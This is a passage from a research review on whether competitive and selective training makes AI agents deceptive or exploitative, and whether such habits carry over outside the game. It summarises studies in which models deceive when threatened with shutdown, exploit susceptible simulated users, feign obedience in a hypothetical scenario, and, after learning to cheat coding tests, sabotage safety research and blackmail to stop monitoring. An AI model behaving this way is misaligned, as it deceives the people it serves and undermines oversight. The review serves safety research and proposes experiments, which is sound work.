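| Ying and colleagues | One agent's instructions | A simulated client | No | More wins, slightly more deception |
| El and Zou | A model's weights | A simulated audience | No | Usually more false claims |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, token charges | Which instructions survived | Profit | No, it ignored accuracy | Mostly wrong answers |
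| Pilgrim and colleagues, fines | Which instructions survived | Profit | Yes | Mostly right answers |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Which strategies survived | Wealth, through donors' choices | Yes, donors saw true records | More cooperation in some Claude runs |
| Han and colleagues, shared pool | Each agent's choices | Payoffs set by the rules | No claims to check | More investment when success was easy |

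The table doesn't prove that checking caused the different results, because the experiments also differ in many other ways. A direct test would keep the bidding contest the same and vary only how often the client learns the truth.

Such a client wouldn't need to catch every lie. Suppose an honest bid wins 40% of contracts, and a false promise would win 70% if nobody checked it. If the client detects a share d of false promises and rejects those bids, lying wins

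0.7 × (1 − d).

This falls below 40% once the client catches more than three in seven lies. If lying also carried a fine, a lower detection rate would be enough. But the checks have to affect which agents get copied. If a developer copies the winners before their promises come due, false promises will still count as successes.

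## Do strategies learned in competition carry over outside it?

A model that learns to win contracts with false promises might lie only when it bids for contracts, or it might become less honest in general. The argument that competition leaves lasting traits has four steps:

1. Training rewards agents for doing better than others.
2. Harmful traits, such as deceptiveness or spite, help an agent do better than others.
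3. Training instils those traits, rather than tactics that work only in the training game.
4. The traits appear in new settings.

No experiment has yet tested both whether league training selects for exploitative strategies and whether those strategies then carry over outside competition. Language models carry some habits from the games they train on into other settings. But in the closest test of honesty so far, a model trained on games of deception became more evasive without becoming less truthful overall.

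### Three versions of the argument

Hammond and colleagues find it plausible that evolution selected for vengefulness, aggression and dishonesty in humans, and say competitive training could select for the same traits in AI systems. This might happen if developers select systems on relative performance, or give them opposed objectives, such as controlling the same limited resource.

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks argued more broadly that selection acts on finished AI products as well as during training. He argued that competing companies and armed forces will copy whichever AI agents serve them best. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less scrupulous agent will tend to do better and spread. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish because of how they behave, whether or not they intend harm. This version of the argument hardly depends on the last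 two steps, because the selection happens in the same setting as the harm. Evidence that habits stay inside a training game therefore does little to weaken it.

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo (2020) imagines agents that spend most of their training in a rich simulated world, competing for something like virtual food. Motivations that help in almost any situation there, such as amassing resources and building coalitions, would become deeply ingrained. Suppose developers then fine-tune one of these agents to run a company, training it only briefly on the new task. The agent could lose its drive to amass resources, or it could infer that feigning obedience is the best way to amass them later. Ngo thinks feigned obedience is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, whereas losing the drive means undoing a very long period of training.

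Ngo's remedy is to put human instructions into the simulated world and reward agents heavily for obeying them, especially when the instructions conflict with their existing motivations. A commenter objected that agents could learn to obey only to survive and gain resources. Ngo shared the concern but hoped it would help to start this training about 20% of the way through rather than at the very end.

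### Does competition reward harmful traits?

One objection is that developers choose what to reward, and can choose which agents get copied in a way that gives them little reason to hurt rivals. Developers can even use competition to make models safer, as in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other. Ngo answers that in a rich enough world, most behaviour would come from interactions between agents and would depend little on the exact reward. Hendrycks adds that developers compete too, so a careful one may lose out to a careless one.

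Competition can also favour reciprocity. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of these, such as tit for tat, and behaved similarly. But reciprocity protects only partners that can retaliate or leave. Weis and colleagues' agents, for instance, mostly defected against partners that didn't retaliate.

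In *Lying to Win* (2026), framing a game as something to win or lose didn't make any of three models deceive. Two of them did deceive when the prompt threatened them with shutdown, in 27% and 42% of games. Because the models had not trained on the game, these results show how they respond to a prompt and leave open what they would learn from competition.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether training teaches models to exploit susceptible people. They trained 11 language models with simulated users and rewarded each response according to how satisfied the user would be. Half of the users were easy to please with harmful answers. One of these, an aspiring fashion model, wanted encouragement to start smoking to stay thin. They measured how much more harmfully each language model treated the susceptible users than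 the others.

Whether larger models exploited users more depended on the setting. As therapy chatbots, larger models exploited susceptible users much less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. When giving general advice or discussing politics, they exploited users more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

In the therapy setting, the larger models generally earned high rewards with far less harm, so exploitation wasn't necessary for success. It still seemed to help a little, because the model with the highest reward in each family was also the most harmful. The models had no rivals, so the experiment can't show whether competition would have made the safer approach harder to sustain.

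### Traits or tactics?

Evolution is arguably a weak analogy for training, because human aggression had to be useful across many situations and generations, whereas an agent that trains on one game can learn exactly what that game rewards. Hammond and colleagues accept that AI systems differ from organisms but note that AI systems can change and spread much faster. That speed makes selection more powerful, but selection could still produce narrow tactics rather than general traits.

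There is good evidence that some general skills carry over. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, practised only these games, yet its average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7%.

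The researchers used another model to label the reasoning in the games and the mathematics solutions. Late in training, working through a problem case by case appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. Calculating expected values, which is more specific to gambling, appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

Liu and colleagues report no test of honesty or cooperation. Their closest measure is the win rate against a fixed opponent in an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception, which rose from 50% to 84%. But a model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information, reached 80%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from general skill at following rules and playing games, not from practice at deceiving.

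*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used games that do reward deception. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves hide among four villagers, who try to identify them and vote them out. Qwen3-4B first imitated winning play by stronger models, then learned from wins and losses in three hidden-role games, always against the same opponent, Gemma-3-27B.

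The researchers tested it on these games and three others, against both Gemma and a model it had never played:

| | Before learning from wins and losses | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden side, against Gemma** | 52% | 74% |
| **Hidden side, against the unfamiliar model** | 38% | 38% |
| **Majority side, against Gemma** | 44% | 61% |
| **Majority side, against the unfamiliar model** | 41% | 57% |

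Success at finding hidden players carried over to a new opponent, but success at hiding did not. The model had apparently learned tactics that worked on Gemma more than a general tendency to deceive. He and colleagues suggest that learning transferable deception may require more diverse opponents. If so, the variety of opponents in a league, which makes agents more robust, could also make deception more likely to carry over.

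### Honesty outside the game

The argument's last step can't apply to agents that only play StarCraft, but it can apply to language models. He and colleagues tested theirs on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which the model has a reason to conceal bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. They ran 290 conversations at each stage of training:

| | Truthful | Partial lies | Outright lies |
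|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| **After imitating winning play** | 26% | 27% | 47% |
| **After 180 steps of learning from wins and losses** | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| **After 240 steps** | 24% | 45% | 31% |

Learning from wins and losses replaced outright lies with partial ones, such as concealing the problem or giving vague answers, but the share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly. A test that counted only false statements would have shown an improvement.

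The model's play changed in a similar way. When it was a hidden player, statements that contradicted the information it had fell from 13% of its speeches to 7%, while accusations against players its information showed to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. Other players could check a false statement against the record of the game, but they couldn't disprove a suspicion.

This parallel suggests that a style of deception carried over, but the evidence is weak. The figures come from one training run, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on a task without opponents. The model also played on the majority side, where sharing information helped it win, so playing as a hidden player may not explain the whole change.

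### When cheating spreads

Experiments without opponents offer stronger evidence that misconduct can spread. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced this kind of spread in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran.

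The researchers then checked for unrelated misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misconduct rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise reports that cheating learned in one kind of task spread to others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues found that a model trained to game coding rewards also became more sycophantic.

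Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, limited the spread of misconduct. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that never cheated. Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the model beforehand, with about 56,000 invented documents, that cheating helps developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view when asked, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents. Jose and Stastny note that another group's replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so the method may not be reliable.

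These results may help explain why training on games of deception didn't make He and colleagues' model less truthful overall. Everyone playing Werewolves knows that some players will lie, so the rules may act like a prompt that permits lying. No one has tested this explanation. Even if it is correct, it would give little reassurance about a model that learned to mislead clients, who have not agreed to rules that allow lying.

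Permission may also hide misconduct without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user. Models trained with prompts that permitted the behaviour did well in ordinary tests, but some misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the old one, even if the new prompt asked for honesty. The problem was smaller when a model learned from its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one comparison, this cut misaligned answers to the original permission prompt from 22% to 12%.

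Mixing in good examples had a similar effect. When 20% of the training examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers like code, the share rose to 22%. A model trained on a bargaining game might likewise seem honest in conversation but deceive in a real negotiation that looks like the game.

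Ngo doubts that fine-tuning removes such habits, and the evidence is mixed. After GPT-4o was trained only on insecure code, training it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced misaligned answers to 0.4%, even with the code format. But Dubiński and colleagues point out that in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, safety training on conversations left up to 70% of the misconduct in place on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Fine-tuning may therefore work best in settings that resemble the fine-tuning data.

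### An experiment that would separate the causes

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues asked whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether any such effect survives fine-tuning or appears in new tasks. They described such questions as largely unanswered. The transfer experiments above don't resolve them, because none varied how agents were selected within the same game and then tested those agents outside it.

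The model controlled one player in He and colleagues' main run and a whole team or both teams in other runs. They reported AI-LieDar results only for the main run, so testing saved versions of the model from the other runs would be an easy first step.

A full experiment would use the same starting model, game and amount of computing power throughout. The game should be mixed-motive, because in a zero-sum game copying the winner of a match rewards the same behaviour as copying by average payoff. Bargaining with private information and free messages would give agents a chance to cooperate, extort or lie. Four comparisons would separate the main causes:

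| Comparison | What a difference outside the game would suggest |
|---|---|
| **Copying by average payoff, or copying the winner of each match** | Pressure to finish ahead of a rival has a lasting effect |
| **Copying by average payoff, or copying at random** | Selection adds something to what each agent learns |
| **Playing only one's own copy, or playing a league with exploiters** | Matchmaking has a lasting effect |
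| **Playing the game with random copying, or solving puzzles alone** | Learning from the game has a lasting effect even without selection |

The researchers would then test the agents outside the game, before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and compare them with the starting model, since many models deceive before any competitive training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) provides 38 games that cover trust, fairness and cooperation. Other tests should include partners that can't retaliate and situations that imply nobody is watching. Agents that misbehave only when a prompt resembles the training game have probably learned tactics, while misconduct in unrelated tasks would be evidence of a trait. Because self-play can also improve reasoning, the researchers would need to check that a more deceptive agent isn't simply more capable.

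Comparing honesty between training conditions would require several populations per condition. When He and colleagues repeated a lighter version of their training ten times, win rates in unfamiliar games had a standard deviation of up to 3.3 percentage points across runs. If honesty scores varied as much, reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about eight populations per condition. Each population would count only once, however many agents it contained, because agents copied from one another aren't independent samples.
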